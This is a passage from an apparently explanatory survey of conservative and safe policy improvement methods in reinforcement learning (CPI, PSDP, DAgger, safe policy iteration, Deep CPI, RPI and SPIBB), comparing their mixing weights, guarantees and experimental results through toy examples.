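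Kakade and Langford suggest giving D some weight in the restart distribution. This allows CPI to improve the value from D when candidates with large advantages exist there, but Kakade and Langford do not prove that it will. An operator who must not harm current users could also estimate each candidate's score from D and reject candidates whose score is not clearly positive. In example B, this rule would reject the useful first step of playing b only in G, since its score from D is zero. An operator with a simulator can avoid this conflict by running all the rounds in the simulator and comparing only the final policy with the real baseline.

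### What if the chooser has a limited set of policies?

The bound on the gap compares the final policy with the best of all policies, but in practice a chooser searches only a limited class, such as the policies a given neural network can represent. If the best-scoring policy is outside that class, the chooser's error ε can be large no matter how much data it has.

One condition that avoids this is *policy completeness*, which requires that, for every policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that takes, in every state, the action with the highest value under the original policy. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that CPI can fail without it, even if the restart distribution covers the states well and the class contains an optimal policy. They left open whether another algorithm could succeed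 in that setting. They also proved that no algorithm can always find a nearly best member of the class with a reasonable number of runs if the class need not contain an optimal policy.

Weaker conditions can be enough if they rule out bad stopping points. *Policy Search* (Scherrer and Geist, 2013) proves that any approximate local optimum of a search over policies has a guarantee relative to the global optimum, under conditions on the policy class and the starting distribution. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) assumes *variational gradient dominance*. Roughly, whenever a policy is much worse than the best in its class, some other policy in the class has a clearly positive score against it.

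Sherman and colleagues treat CPI as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which improves a curved objective by repeatedly finding the best point on a straight-line approximation and moving part of the way towards it. In CPI, the single-step score provides that approximation. By choosing the mixing weights differently, they reduce the number of rounds from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, where ε is the desired accuracy.

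### Faster methods

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares CPI with greedy policy iteration and with a version of *policy search by dynamic programming* (PSDP). PSDP builds a plan backwards, starting with a policy for the last decision. Each new round chooses a policy for the preceding decision, assuming that the policies already chosen will make the decisions after it. The finished plan uses the newest policy first and the oldest last. For tasks without a fixed end, Scherrer suggests repeating the plan.

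PSDP can make full switches because it evaluates each action assuming that particular policies will make the later decisions, and the finished plan uses exactly those policies. Greedy policy iteration evaluates each action assuming that the current policy will make the later decisions, but then replaces that policy.

In the table below, ε is the chooser's error in each round, and the formulas leave out constants. Each error term is multiplied by a mismatch coefficient, which compares the restart distribution with the states in the second column.

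| Method | States in the mismatch coefficient | Error term | Rounds | Policies stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy iteration | Those that any sequence of policies can reach | ε/(1 − γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| CPI | Those that an optimal policy visits | ε/(1 − γ)² | 1/ε² | One per round |
| PSDP | Those that an optimal policy visits | ε · log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) | One per round |

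The coefficient for greedy policy iteration can be far larger than the one for CPI. Scherrer gives the example of a starting state with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No restart distribution can cover all these states well, so the greedy coefficient is infinite for any restart distribution. The coefficient for CPI is 1 if the restart distribution matches the states that an optimal policy visits.

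PSDP has the same coefficient as CPI and needs far fewer rounds. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, Scherrer's formula gives 53 rounds for PSDP, compared with the limit of 720,000 for CPI. PSDP's error term is slightly worse, by a logarithmic factor.

Both methods have to store every policy they find. A CPI mixture after 1,000 rounds can contain 1,000 candidates, each of which may be a separate neural network. Scherrer and Lesner's method saves memory by cycling through only the last m policies, and its guarantee approaches that of PSDP as m grows. Sherman and colleagues instead approximate each new mixture with a single policy, so their variant of CPI never holds more than two policies in memory.

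### Are the small steps worth it?

Scherrer tested the methods on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states, adding noise and approximation error to the greedy step. He left out the original CPI because it ran for several million rounds on a 100-state problem before stopping. He instead tested one version with a fixed weight of 0.1 and another that tries a range of larger weights in each round and picks the best.

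Greedy policy iteration varied most between runs and tended to do worst on average. PSDP and the two versions of CPI did about equally well on average, but PSDP varied much less. The CPI version that searched for a weight usually converged in fewer than 10 rounds, and always in fewer than 20. This suggests that the original CPI is slow mostly because of its worst-case weights, and that mixing itself can be fast.

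The differences between the methods nearly disappeared in problems where each action could lead to many different states. In these problems, chance spreads the runs over the states under any policy, so changing the policy has less effect on which states the runs visit.

In *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based Policy Iteration*, Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2012) compared CPI with the greedy method theoretically and found that CPI needs more rounds, and therefore more samples, to reach the same accuracy. CPI can also converge to a policy that is no better than the greedy method's. The advantage they confirmed is that CPI improves the policy in every round.

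That advantage matters most when each intermediate policy makes decisions for real users. If all the rounds run in a simulator, a temporary loss harms nobody, so the operator can use a faster method and test the final policy before releasing it.

### Starting from an expert

Mixing can also start from a baseline that is too good to improve on but is unavailable in normal use. In *imitation learning*, this baseline is an expert, such as a human driver, whom a program learns to copy. The simplest approach trains the program to predict the expert's action in the states the expert visits. But a mistake can lead the program to a state the expert never visits, where it has no training and may make more mistakes.

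Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the loss of a program trained to imitate an expert. The bound grows with the square of the number of decisions, T. If the program makes mistakes in 1% of the expert's states, it can make up to 0.01 × T² mistakes in a run of its own, so when T = 100 it could make a mistake at every decision.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, which uses mixing to move gradually from an expert to a learned policy. SEARN is designed for tasks whose outputs have many parts, such as a grammatical label for each word in a sentence. The expert looks up the correct labels in the training data, so it does very well there but cannot label new sentences.

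In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on the training examples. At every decision, it tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish, and records the final loss. SEARN then trains a classifier to choose actions with a low loss and mixes it into the current policy with weight β. SEARN removes the original policy once its weight is almost zero.

Daumé and colleagues adapted the CPI proof to show that one round raises the expected loss by at most

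Tβℓ + ½T²β²c.

Here ℓ is the new classifier's average loss in the single-step tests, and c is the largest possible loss on an example, averaged over the examples. The first term covers runs with one action from the new classifier, and the second covers runs with two or more. The guarantee has a different purpose from CPI's. The process starts with an excellent policy and moves away from it, so each round can make the policy worse, and the theorem limits how much worse it can get in total.

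With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final loss exceeds that of the first policy by at most 2T ln T times the classifiers' average loss, plus (1 + ln T)c/T, where c is the largest possible loss. For a sentence of 20 words (T = 20), this means about 48,000 rounds, and the second term is 20% of c. In practice, Daumé and colleagues choose much larger weights by testing them on separate data. The theoretical weight is based on the assumption that each new classifier always disagrees with the current policy, which rarely happens.

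SEARN has a weakness similar to the one in example B. Its single-step tests can miss a safe option that is always more than one change away from the sequence that looks best in noisy training data.

SMILe, one of Ross and Bagnell's two methods, starts by always following the expert. In each round, it trains a new policy to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture visits, then transfers a fraction α of the expert's remaining probability to that policy. For a task of T steps, with α of order 1/T² and about T² log T rounds, the extra loss relative to the expert grows almost linearly with T for some classes of problems.

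### Why did DAgger drop the mixture?

The final SMILe mixture still contains all the early policies. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first learned policy makes 11.4% of the decisions after SMILe removes the expert, while the last makes only 1.5%. But the first policy was trained only on states the expert visited, so it has had the least training in recovering from mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, objected that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. Their alternative, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), pools the data instead of mixing the policies. In each round, it runs the newest policy, records what the expert would have done in each state the policy reached, and trains a single new policy on the records from all rounds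 so far.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one good policy, but not to have improved in every round, so the operator has to test the policies to pick one. The guaranteed policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uT times the average rate of disagreement with the expert, plus a constant. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every later decision. It is small if the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

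Unlike SEARN, DAgger does not measure how much harm each mistake does. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where some departures from the expert's steering matter far more than others.

Ross and colleagues compared the methods in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. After 20 rounds of one training lap each, the SMILe policy still fell off the track about twice per lap, partly because its random choices were sometimes bad. The DAgger policy never fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger also did better than SMILe, and better than SEARN at every mixing weight they tried. SEARN was unstable with a weight of 1, which means switching fully to the new policy in every round.

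In a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, switching fully to the new policy in every round did about as well as DAgger, which identified 85.5% of letters correctly. SEARN and SMILe with a weight of 0.1 did significantly worse. Ross and colleagues explain that the policy affects only a small part of its next input, its guess at the previous letter. The images of the remaining letters stay the same whatever it guesses, so a full switch carries little risk and small steps only slow learning.

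## How large can the mixing weight be?

In the handwriting task, small steps slowed learning without preventing harm. Kakade and Langford's simple rule requires small steps in every task, because its weight never exceeds (1 − γ)/4, which is 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. Even if every round of CPI used this maximum, the original baseline would make more than half of the decisions after 276 rounds. With R = 1 and a score of 0.01, the weight is 0.000025, and the baseline's share of decisions takes about 28,000 rounds to fall to half.

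The rule is so cautious because it uses worst-case values for how much the candidate differs from the baseline and how much the candidate's advantage varies between states. Pirotta and colleagues (2013) replaced these with the actual values for the two policies and called the method *safe policy iteration*. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) tightened the bound and added a new version of the algorithm.

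### A weight based on the two policies

The average of g(s), the candidate's expected advantage, can be lower over the states the mixture visits than over those the baseline visits. A bound on the gain has to limit this difference, which Metelli and colleagues do in two steps.

The first step is to bound how far the state distribution can move. The *total variation distance* between two policies in a state is half the summed absolute difference between their action probabilities. It is 0 if the policies act alike and 1 if they never choose the same action. Let TV be the average of this distance between the candidate and the baseline, over the baseline's states. The absolute differences between the mixture's state distribution and the baseline's then add up to at most 2αγ · TV/(1 − γ). States where the two policies agree add nothing to this bound, because it makes no difference which policy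 the coin selects there.

The next step limits how much this movement can change the average of g. Both distributions add up to 1, so any share of time that leaves one state must enter another. If g is the same everywhere, the average therefore cannot change at all. In general, it can fall by at most half the summed difference times the *spread* of g, its largest value over all states minus its smallest. Together, the two steps give

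gain ≥ α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − αγ · TV · spread/(1 − γ)].

As with the simple rule, the right side is a parabola in α. It peaks at

α = (1 − γ)𝔸 / (2γ · TV · spread),

where the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/(4γ · TV · spread). If the formula gives a weight above 1, the operator can switch fully to the candidate, and the bound is still positive. In the worst case, TV is 1 and the spread is 2R, and the weight is then the simple rule's weight divided by γ.

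For the earlier examples, the formula allows much larger weights:

| Candidate | Simple rule | Safe policy iteration | Weight with the largest true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | 0.00025 | 0.017 | 0.167 |
| Prompt only fresh users | 0.00053 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Always play b (example A) | 0.00025 | 0.0093 | 0.106 |

"Prompt only fresh users" gets the largest weight because its advantage is positive for both kinds of user and varies by only 0.0125. The guaranteed gain is 0.018, compared with 0.00006 under the simple rule, and the true gain at the new weight is 0.034.

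The formula also changes which candidate is best. For CPI, the greedy candidate is always best, because the guaranteed gain depends only on the score. Under the new bound, a candidate with a lower score can have a larger guaranteed gain if it is closer to the current policy. Metelli and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the previous round's candidate when its guaranteed gain is larger than that of the new greedy one. Changing candidates often keeps the distance large, which keeps the weights small.

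### The spread includes states nobody has visited

In example A, the baseline never leaves state H. An operator who measured the spread from the baseline's runs would see only one advantage, +0.01, and conclude that the spread was zero. The formula would then allow a full switch, which loses 0.184. The correct spread is 0.06 because it includes the advantage of −0.05 in state F, which never appears in the data.

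Metelli and colleagues note that estimating such extremes accurately takes many samples. When their algorithm has to learn from runs, it therefore replaces the spread with a worst-case limit and estimates only the score. If the estimate is Â and its margin of error is ε, the weight becomes

α = (1 − γ)(Â − ε) / (4γR · TV²),

where TV is now the largest distance between the two policies in any state. In the first round this may be hardly better than the simple rule, because a greedy candidate often disagrees completely with the current policy somewhere. But if the candidate stays the same, each round of mixing brings the current policy closer to it. TV then shrinks and the allowed weight can grow.

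This version doesn't require advantages in unvisited states, but it still requires the largest distance between the policies over all states. An operator can calculate the distance in any one state from the two policies' probabilities, without running either policy. Finding the maximum is harder when there are very many states.

### One weight, or one for each state?

A single weight applies the candidate's good and bad choices equally often. Metelli and colleagues compare it with two more flexible schemes.

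The *per-state* scheme gives a weight of zero to every state where the candidate has no positive advantage. In the other states, it moves the action probabilities towards the candidate's until they have changed by a fixed amount or reached the candidate's. This amount is the same in every state, and the algorithm chooses it to maximise a lower bound on the gain. The *per-action* scheme also chooses which actions gain and lose probability within each state. It moves probability from the actions with the lowest values to those with the highest, as far as the candidate's probabilities allow. With two actions, the schemes are identical.

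For "always prompt", the per-state scheme prompts fresh users more often and leaves the policy for tired users unchanged. The resulting candidate helps at every weight, although a full switch to the original would be harmful.

But the flexible schemes use a looser bound, because the tighter one is hard to optimise over many weights. For "always prompt", the per-state weight for fresh users is 0.0024, and the guaranteed gain is 0.0002. The single weight of 0.017 guarantees a gain of 0.0008, even though it also leads to more prompts for tired users.

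The flexible schemes also need more data. To decide in which states to change the policy, the operator has to estimate the candidate's advantage in each state separately. This requires runs that start in that state, which usually means using a simulator.

### Experiments with safe policy iteration

Metelli and colleagues first tested the methods with exact values on a *chain walk*. The program moves left or right along a line of 50 states, each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time, and only two states give a reward. Greedy policy iteration found the best policy in one round. Safe policy iteration with a single weight took 44 rounds, the per-state scheme took more than 100, and CPI was much slower than either. Switching fully to the greedy policy is safe when the values are exact, so the smaller steps only slowed the other methods down.

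CPI's weight is always below 1, so the method can approach a deterministic best policy but never reach it. The single-weight method can reach it, because its weight can rise to 1 as the policy nears the candidate. Metelli and colleagues proved that it does so in a finite number of rounds if values are exact, every policy visits every state, and there is only one best policy.

They then estimated the values from runs on a chain of four states. These are the averages over ten trials with γ = 0.5 and an accuracy setting of 0.05:

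| Method | Rounds | Final value, as a share of the best | Decisions sampled per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 262 | 89% | 1.9 million |
| Single weight | 17 | 89% | 1.9 million |
| Per-state weights | 15 | 100% | 13.3 million |

The single weight gave the same result as CPI with about a sixteenth of the data. The per-state scheme used about six times as much data in total as the single weight but found the best policy. With γ = 0.65 and a coarser accuracy setting, it took 249 rounds, compared with 119 for CPI, though CPI stopped at 57% of the best value.

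Greedy policy iteration did worse on the four-state chain when the values were estimated using a formula with too few parameters. It oscillated between two poor policies, while both versions of safe policy iteration and CPI with a constant weight of 0.5 found the best one. CPI was very quick with that weight, but the researchers had chosen it by trying four values.

A similar pattern appeared in a grid world where the goal is to avoid the walls, but random moves can lead into them. Greedy policy iteration kept switching between the best policy and worse ones. The per-action scheme reached the best policy and stayed there, using 260,050 sampled decisions per round. CPI and the single-weight method used 10,000 per round and improved slowly. CPI with a constant weight of 0.05 quickly reached a good policy but settled at a slightly lower value. The researchers used far fewer samples than their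 theory requires, so the guarantees did not apply to any of the methods.

In simplified blackjack, the chooser could pick from only three policies. Greedy policy iteration cycled among them, while CPI and the single-weight method settled on mixtures of them. The flexible schemes found better policies by combining different candidates in different states, which a single weight cannot do. Metelli and colleagues set γ to only 0.8 in this game to make the method less conservative.

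### Larger changes where the choice matters more

*A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright, 2016) also changes the policy by different amounts in different states, but the program calculates the change for each state only when it reaches that state.

1. Estimate the value of each action under the current policy.
2. Construct a slightly worse policy, ν, by moving some probability to the action with the lowest value. Stop when ν's average action value is below the current policy's by exactly the variance of the action values under ν.
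3. Multiply ν's probability for each action by 1 + sΔ, where Δ is the action's value minus ν's average and s is a step size.

Step 3 raises the average action value by s times the variance. With s = 1, this exactly restores what step 2 removed, so the new policy has the same value as the current one. With a larger s, the value rises. If the estimates are exact, the gain from a given starting distribution is at least

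(s − 1)/(1 − γ) · average variance of the action values under ν,

where the average is over the states that the new policy visits. A variance is never negative, so a change in the state distribution cannot turn the gain into a loss. The step size has an upper limit because every probability in step 3 must stay non-negative.

CPI's guaranteed gain depends on the square of an average, while this guaranteed gain depends on an average of squares. Suppose the choice of action makes a difference of N in one state out of ten and none in the others. The square of the average difference is 0.01N², while the average of the squares is 0.1N². The comparison is rough because the two averages are over states visited by different policies.

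The method has two restrictions that CPI does not. The reward may depend only on the state, which rules out the toy app as described. The starting policy must also choose randomly between actions of different value. If it always takes the same action in each state, as the baseline in example A does, the variance is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

On the 50-state chain with exact values, the method found the best policy in fewer than 10 rounds. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a figure of 274 rounds for the 2013 version of safe policy iteration. On the four-state chain, the method improved the policy steadily when each estimate averaged four runs, but it did not improve on the starting policy with only one run per estimate.

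They also simulated balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 3,000 steps. After 100 rounds, CPI kept the pole up for fewer than 15 steps. With a step size of 100, the new method learned to balance it in two rounds. The step size that is safe without further measurement was only 1.17 in this problem, so the fastest result came from a setting they had not shown to be safe.

*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) tests a separate learning rate for each state in an algorithm that does not mix policies. The separate rates sped up learning in most of the experiments but helped less in CartPole, another pole-balancing task, possibly because neighbouring states there behave alike. Updating a rate for every state can also be impractical when there are very many states.

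### What does a search for the weight give up?

An operator can also ignore the formulas, try several weights and keep the one that works best, as in Scherrer's faster version of CPI. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that such a search has no theoretical justification.

A weight from a theorem comes with a guarantee before anyone runs the mixture, but searching for a good weight requires running mixtures, including bad ones. In example A, trying a weight of 1 means running a policy that earns 0.184 less than the baseline, which is the kind of loss mixing is meant to prevent when real users are involved.

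A search also can't detect improvements as small as the single-step test can. The best mixture in example A gains about 0.005, and by the inequality used earlier, estimating the difference between two policies to within 0.005 takes about 350,000 whole runs of each. Because of selection bias, the winning weight must also be tested again on new runs. If it passes, the operator has good evidence for that mixture, but had to use the mixture to get it.

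### Holding a mixture in one neural network

Storing every candidate in a CPI mixture is impractical if each is a neural network. *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) avoids this by training a single network to imitate the mixture.

Their algorithm, Deep CPI, adds a second network for the policy to a deep Q-network (DQN). In each update, the program takes a batch of stored states and calculates the target probabilities for each state:

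(1 − α) · older copy of the policy network + α · action with the highest estimated value.

The program then adjusts the policy network to reduce its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from these targets. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. From time to time, the program replaces the older copy with the current network. Only this network retains the influence of earlier candidates, so the program does not have to store them. If α = 1 and the policy network matches its targets exactly, the algorithm is the same as DQN.

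Vieillard and colleagues state that Deep CPI lacks CPI's guarantees. The stored states come from many older policies, so averaging over them does not give the current policy's single-step score. The program also updates its value estimates one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy, and the policy network only approximates the mixture.

Without approximation errors, the method would still converge to the best value, but more slowly than with a full switch to the new policy each round. Each round multiplies the upper bound on the remaining gap by 1 − α(1 − γ), compared with γ for a full switch. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, halving that bound takes about 693 rounds instead of 69.

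A constant weight made learning more stable but much slower, so Vieillard and colleagues designed weights that change during training. One follows Kakade and Langford's rule:

α = α₀ · (moving average of the estimated score) / (largest action value seen recently).

The researchers replace the 1/4 in the rule with a constant α₀, which they tune by experiment. Another version follows safe policy iteration and divides by the spread of the estimated advantages. Because this can give weights above 1, they also tried dividing by the largest estimated advantage, which keeps the weight at or below α₀.

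These weights are less cautious than the formulas suggest. The program calculates the score as the highest estimated action value minus the policy's average, using the same network that picked the action, so the score can never be negative, even if the candidate is harmful. Unlike CPI, the program does not use fresh runs to calculate the score, so selection bias in noisy estimates also raises the score and therefore the weight.

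In CartPole, a program balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right and earns one point per step, up to 500. Vieillard and colleagues kept DQN's standard settings and trained each version from 50 random starting points. Plain DQN was unstable, both between runs and over time within them, and a constant mixing weight made it markedly more stable. They note that better tuning might also have steadied DQN, so the comparison shows the effect of mixing only under those settings. They also tested mixing on a selection of Atari games, and concluded from both sets of experiments that ideas like CPI's may make deep reinforcement learning better and more stable.

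### Estimates that stay below the true values

All of these weights depend on action values, which a fitted function may get badly wrong in some states. Eshwar and colleagues therefore change how the program estimates values. Their *reliable policy iteration* (RPI) accepts an estimate f only if, for every state and action,

f(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · E[f at the next decision, under the current policy].

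The condition requires the estimate for an action to be at most its immediate reward plus the estimate for what follows. The same limit applies to the estimate for what follows, so we can substitute it into the right side repeatedly until only rewards remain. Their discounted sum is the action's true value, so an f that meets the condition everywhere is never above the true values.

The new estimate must also be at least as high as the previous round's for every state and action. Among the functions that meet both conditions, RPI chooses the one farthest from the previous estimate, which raises the estimates as far as the conditions allow. It then switches fully to the greedy policy for the new estimate.

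Example D, where greedy policy iteration alternated forever between the best and the worst policy, shows how this works. The program has to use w as the value of state 1 and 2w as the value of state 2. State 2 gives no reward and leads to state 1, so the same condition, applied to state values, requires 2w to be at most 0.9w. This rules out any w above 0, so an estimate that starts at w = 0 stays there. Staying then appears to be worth 0.1 and going appears to be worth 0, so the program chooses the best policy, which is to stay, and never switches again.

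But w = 0 contains no information about the future. The program stays because staying has the higher immediate reward, which happens to be the right reason in this problem. RPI does bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is the largest remaining gap between the two sides of the condition, with the best action at the next step, divided by 1 − γ. Here that is 0.1/0.1 = 1, the whole value range. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can get stuck when the function class contains no allowed improvement, and they accept this as a consequence of preventing harmful updates.

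RPI guarantees that the estimates never fall from one round to the next and that each policy's true value is at least its estimate. The true value can still fall between rounds.

The conservative version, CRPI, uses the same estimates but mixes in the greedy candidate. Its weight is

α = [(1 − γ)𝔸_f + (1 − γ)²c] / (2γ · TV · spread_f), up to a maximum of 1.

Here 𝔸_f and spread_f are the candidate's score and spread calculated from f. The slack in the condition is the amount by which the right side exceeds f. The correction c measures whether the candidate prefers actions with more slack, whose values f may therefore understate. If the correction makes the weight zero or negative, the algorithm leaves the correction out. When f equals the true values, there is no slack, and the formula is the one from safe policy iteration.

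The guaranteed gain is again relative to f. If the toy app's baseline has a value of 0.30 under f instead of the true 0.425, a guaranteed gain of 0.02 means only that the mixture is worth at least 0.32. Eshwar and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simpler choice of weight. If the estimates are always within ε of the true values and some further conditions hold, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k rounds, until it is roughly of order √ε.

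The experiments compared the methods on two problems where the program was given the rewards and transition probabilities but had to estimate values with a limited formula. In the first, a shop decides how much stock to order, with 50 stock levels, 50 order sizes and only 75 parameters to describe 2,500 action values. RPI learned fastest and found the best policies on average over 100 trials. CRPI was competitive and beat RPI in some trials, but its results varied more. CPI and safe policy iteration often produced estimates very close to the true values, but their policies were worse.

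The second problem was the 50-state chain walk, with 90 parameters for 100 action values. RPI again did best on average, CRPI was close behind, and CPI did poorly because it learned slowly. The results depended heavily on which randomly generated formula the program used. Eshwar and colleagues tried ten and reported the results for the best one, so a typical formula would probably do worse.

In both problems, the version that switches fully in every round did better on average than the version that mixes. These experiments therefore support keeping the estimates below the true values, but they give no evidence that smaller steps improve the average result. The case for mixing is stronger when the estimates are not kept below the true values, as in the four-state chain where greedy policy iteration oscillated.

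## Can improvement be guaranteed from logged data alone?

An operator may have records of the baseline's decisions but no chance to try anything else. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where a decision's results can take years to appear, so a bad policy could do harm for a long time before anyone noticed. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the search for a better policy using only a fixed record, without the planned deviations of the single-step test.

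Any record can mislead by chance, so the guarantee has to allow for failure:

Pr[η(new) ≥ η(π) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the accepted failure rate and ζ is the loss that the operator will tolerate, which is 0 in the strict version.

The main danger is having little data on some actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that value estimates for these actions can rely on extrapolation, and that errors spread when an algorithm uses those estimates to calculate other values. In the toy walking app, the baseline prompts at random one time in three, so its logs contain both actions. In example A, the baseline never plays b, so the logs contain no evidence about b.

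### Reweighting whole runs

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) estimates a candidate's value from the baseline's runs by *importance sampling*. Each run is weighted by the product of π'(a|s)/π(a|s) over its decisions, so a run the candidate would produce twice as often as the baseline counts double. On average, a run's weight times its return equals the candidate's value, provided the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate would take.

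These weights can become very large. For the candidate "always prompt" in the toy app, each prompt multiplies the weight by 3, and a single decision not to prompt makes the weight 0. Only about one in 59,049 ten-decision runs consists entirely of prompts, and its weight is 59,049. The estimate is right on average, but most sets of logs would contain no such run, so the estimate from them would be zero.

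Mixing the candidate with the baseline makes the weights much smaller. With mixing weight α, each prompt multiplies the run's weight by 1 + 2α, and each decision not to prompt multiplies it by 1 − α. The average weight is still 1, and the average squared weight after T decisions is (1 + 2α²)^T. Dividing the number of runs by the average squared weight gives a rough *effective sample size*.

| Mixing weight α | Average squared weight, 10 decisions | 50 decisions | 210 decisions |
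|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59,049 | 7 × 10²³ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 58 | 6 × 10⁸ | 10³⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 64 |

A participant in the first HeartSteps trial had up to 210 decisions. When α is 0.1, 6,400 logged runs of that length provide about as much information about the mixture as 100 runs of the mixture itself. But mixing makes the improvement harder to detect, because this mixture gains only 0.007 over the baseline.

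Because the baseline already acts at random, the same logs can also provide the single-step score, which needs only one ratio per decision. That ratio is at most 3 here, however long the run is. But the single-step score justifies only a small mixing weight. A good result from whole-run weights can justify a full switch, because those weights include the effects of several candidate actions in a row.

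### A test that can reject every candidate

Thomas and colleagues turn this estimate into a method for choosing a policy.

1. Put a fifth of the logged runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate that seems likely to have a high value and pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's value that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
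4. Accept the candidate if this bound reaches a floor set by the operator, such as an estimate of the baseline's value. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The search does not use the test set, which avoids the selection effect. *SNPL* (2025) also keeps the baseline if no candidate passes, but it can test many candidates. It adds random noise to the candidates' estimated bounds so that the selection depends less on the particular data, and then corrects the final bounds for the selection.

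The strictest bound that Thomas and colleagues use caps each weighted return at a number c, so that a few huge weights cannot dominate. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the lower bound from n test runs is

mean − √(2 · variance · ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where the mean and variance are those of the capped values. Capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. With 1,000 test runs and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.009 for c = 1 and 0.086 for c = 10. Two alternatives, a t-test and a bootstrap, need less data but are only approximately valid.

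In step 2, Thomas and colleagues search only among mixtures with the baseline, to keep the search from fitting the noise in a small training set. For example, if the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose α by *cross-validation*, which repeatedly runs the search on part of the training set and checks the result on the rest. The guarantee comes from the test in step 3, so α can be much larger than Kakade and Langford's rule allows.

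Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill. With the strict bound, the method found an improvement there from 900 runs, or from 400 when it used cross-validated mixtures. A version that repeatedly put accepted policies into use and collected new runs accepted a policy worse than the floor in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%. In a small grid world, CPI needed more runs than the plots covered to make a single change.

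The method is less suitable for long runs. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In example A, the method would reject even the mixtures that improve on the baseline. The logs contain no b, so every run's weight is a product of factors of 1 − α, and the estimate falls below the baseline's value.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

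An operator can also use the logs to build a model of the environment from the observed rewards and next-state frequencies. The model can combine actions that never occurred together in one run. Suppose the baseline in example B occasionally played b. The logs could then contain separate evidence that b in H leads to G and that b in G gives a reward of 1, which is enough to discover the two-step plan. But this method relies on the Markov assumption, which reweighting whole runs does not need.

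The logs are usually consistent with many models of the environment. A cautious operator might accept a candidate policy only if its value in the worst of these models is higher than the baseline's value in the best. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject a policy that is certainly better. In their example, the candidate earns 1 at the start and the baseline earns 0, and both then reach a state worth +10 in one model and −10 in the other. The test compares the candidate's worst total, −9, with the baseline's best, +10, and rejects the candidate, even though the candidate is ahead by 1 whichever model is true.

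Petrik and colleagues therefore calculate how much each candidate policy improves on the baseline within each model, and choose the policy whose smallest improvement is largest. The baseline's improvement over itself is always zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline in every model considered.

The best choice may have to be random. Suppose one new action gains 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, and another gains 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time gains 0.5 on average in both models.

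Finding the exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues propose a shortcut that treats the model as exact for the baseline's own actions. In their grid experiment, the shortcut did significantly better than the other methods when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline has some chance of taking every action, the shortcut treats the whole model as exact.

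### Copying the baseline where data are thin

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), Laroche and colleagues' method, avoids this optimisation problem. The operator sets a threshold N. If the logs contain fewer than N records of an action in some state, the new policy must take that action there with the same probability as the baseline. Policy iteration in the estimated model then distributes the remaining probability among the other actions.

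Suppose the walking app has three actions in some state and the threshold is 50. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Records | Baseline | Estimated action value | Greedy policy | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 120 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Text prompt | 72 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Video prompt | 8 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.04 |

The greedy policy always sends a video because of eight lucky records. If the video's true value is 0.10 and the other estimates are right, the greedy policy is worth 0.10 per decision, compared with 0.328 for the baseline and 0.388 for SPIBB. SPIBB's gain of 0.06 over the baseline doesn't depend on the video's value, because SPIBB and the baseline send the video equally often.

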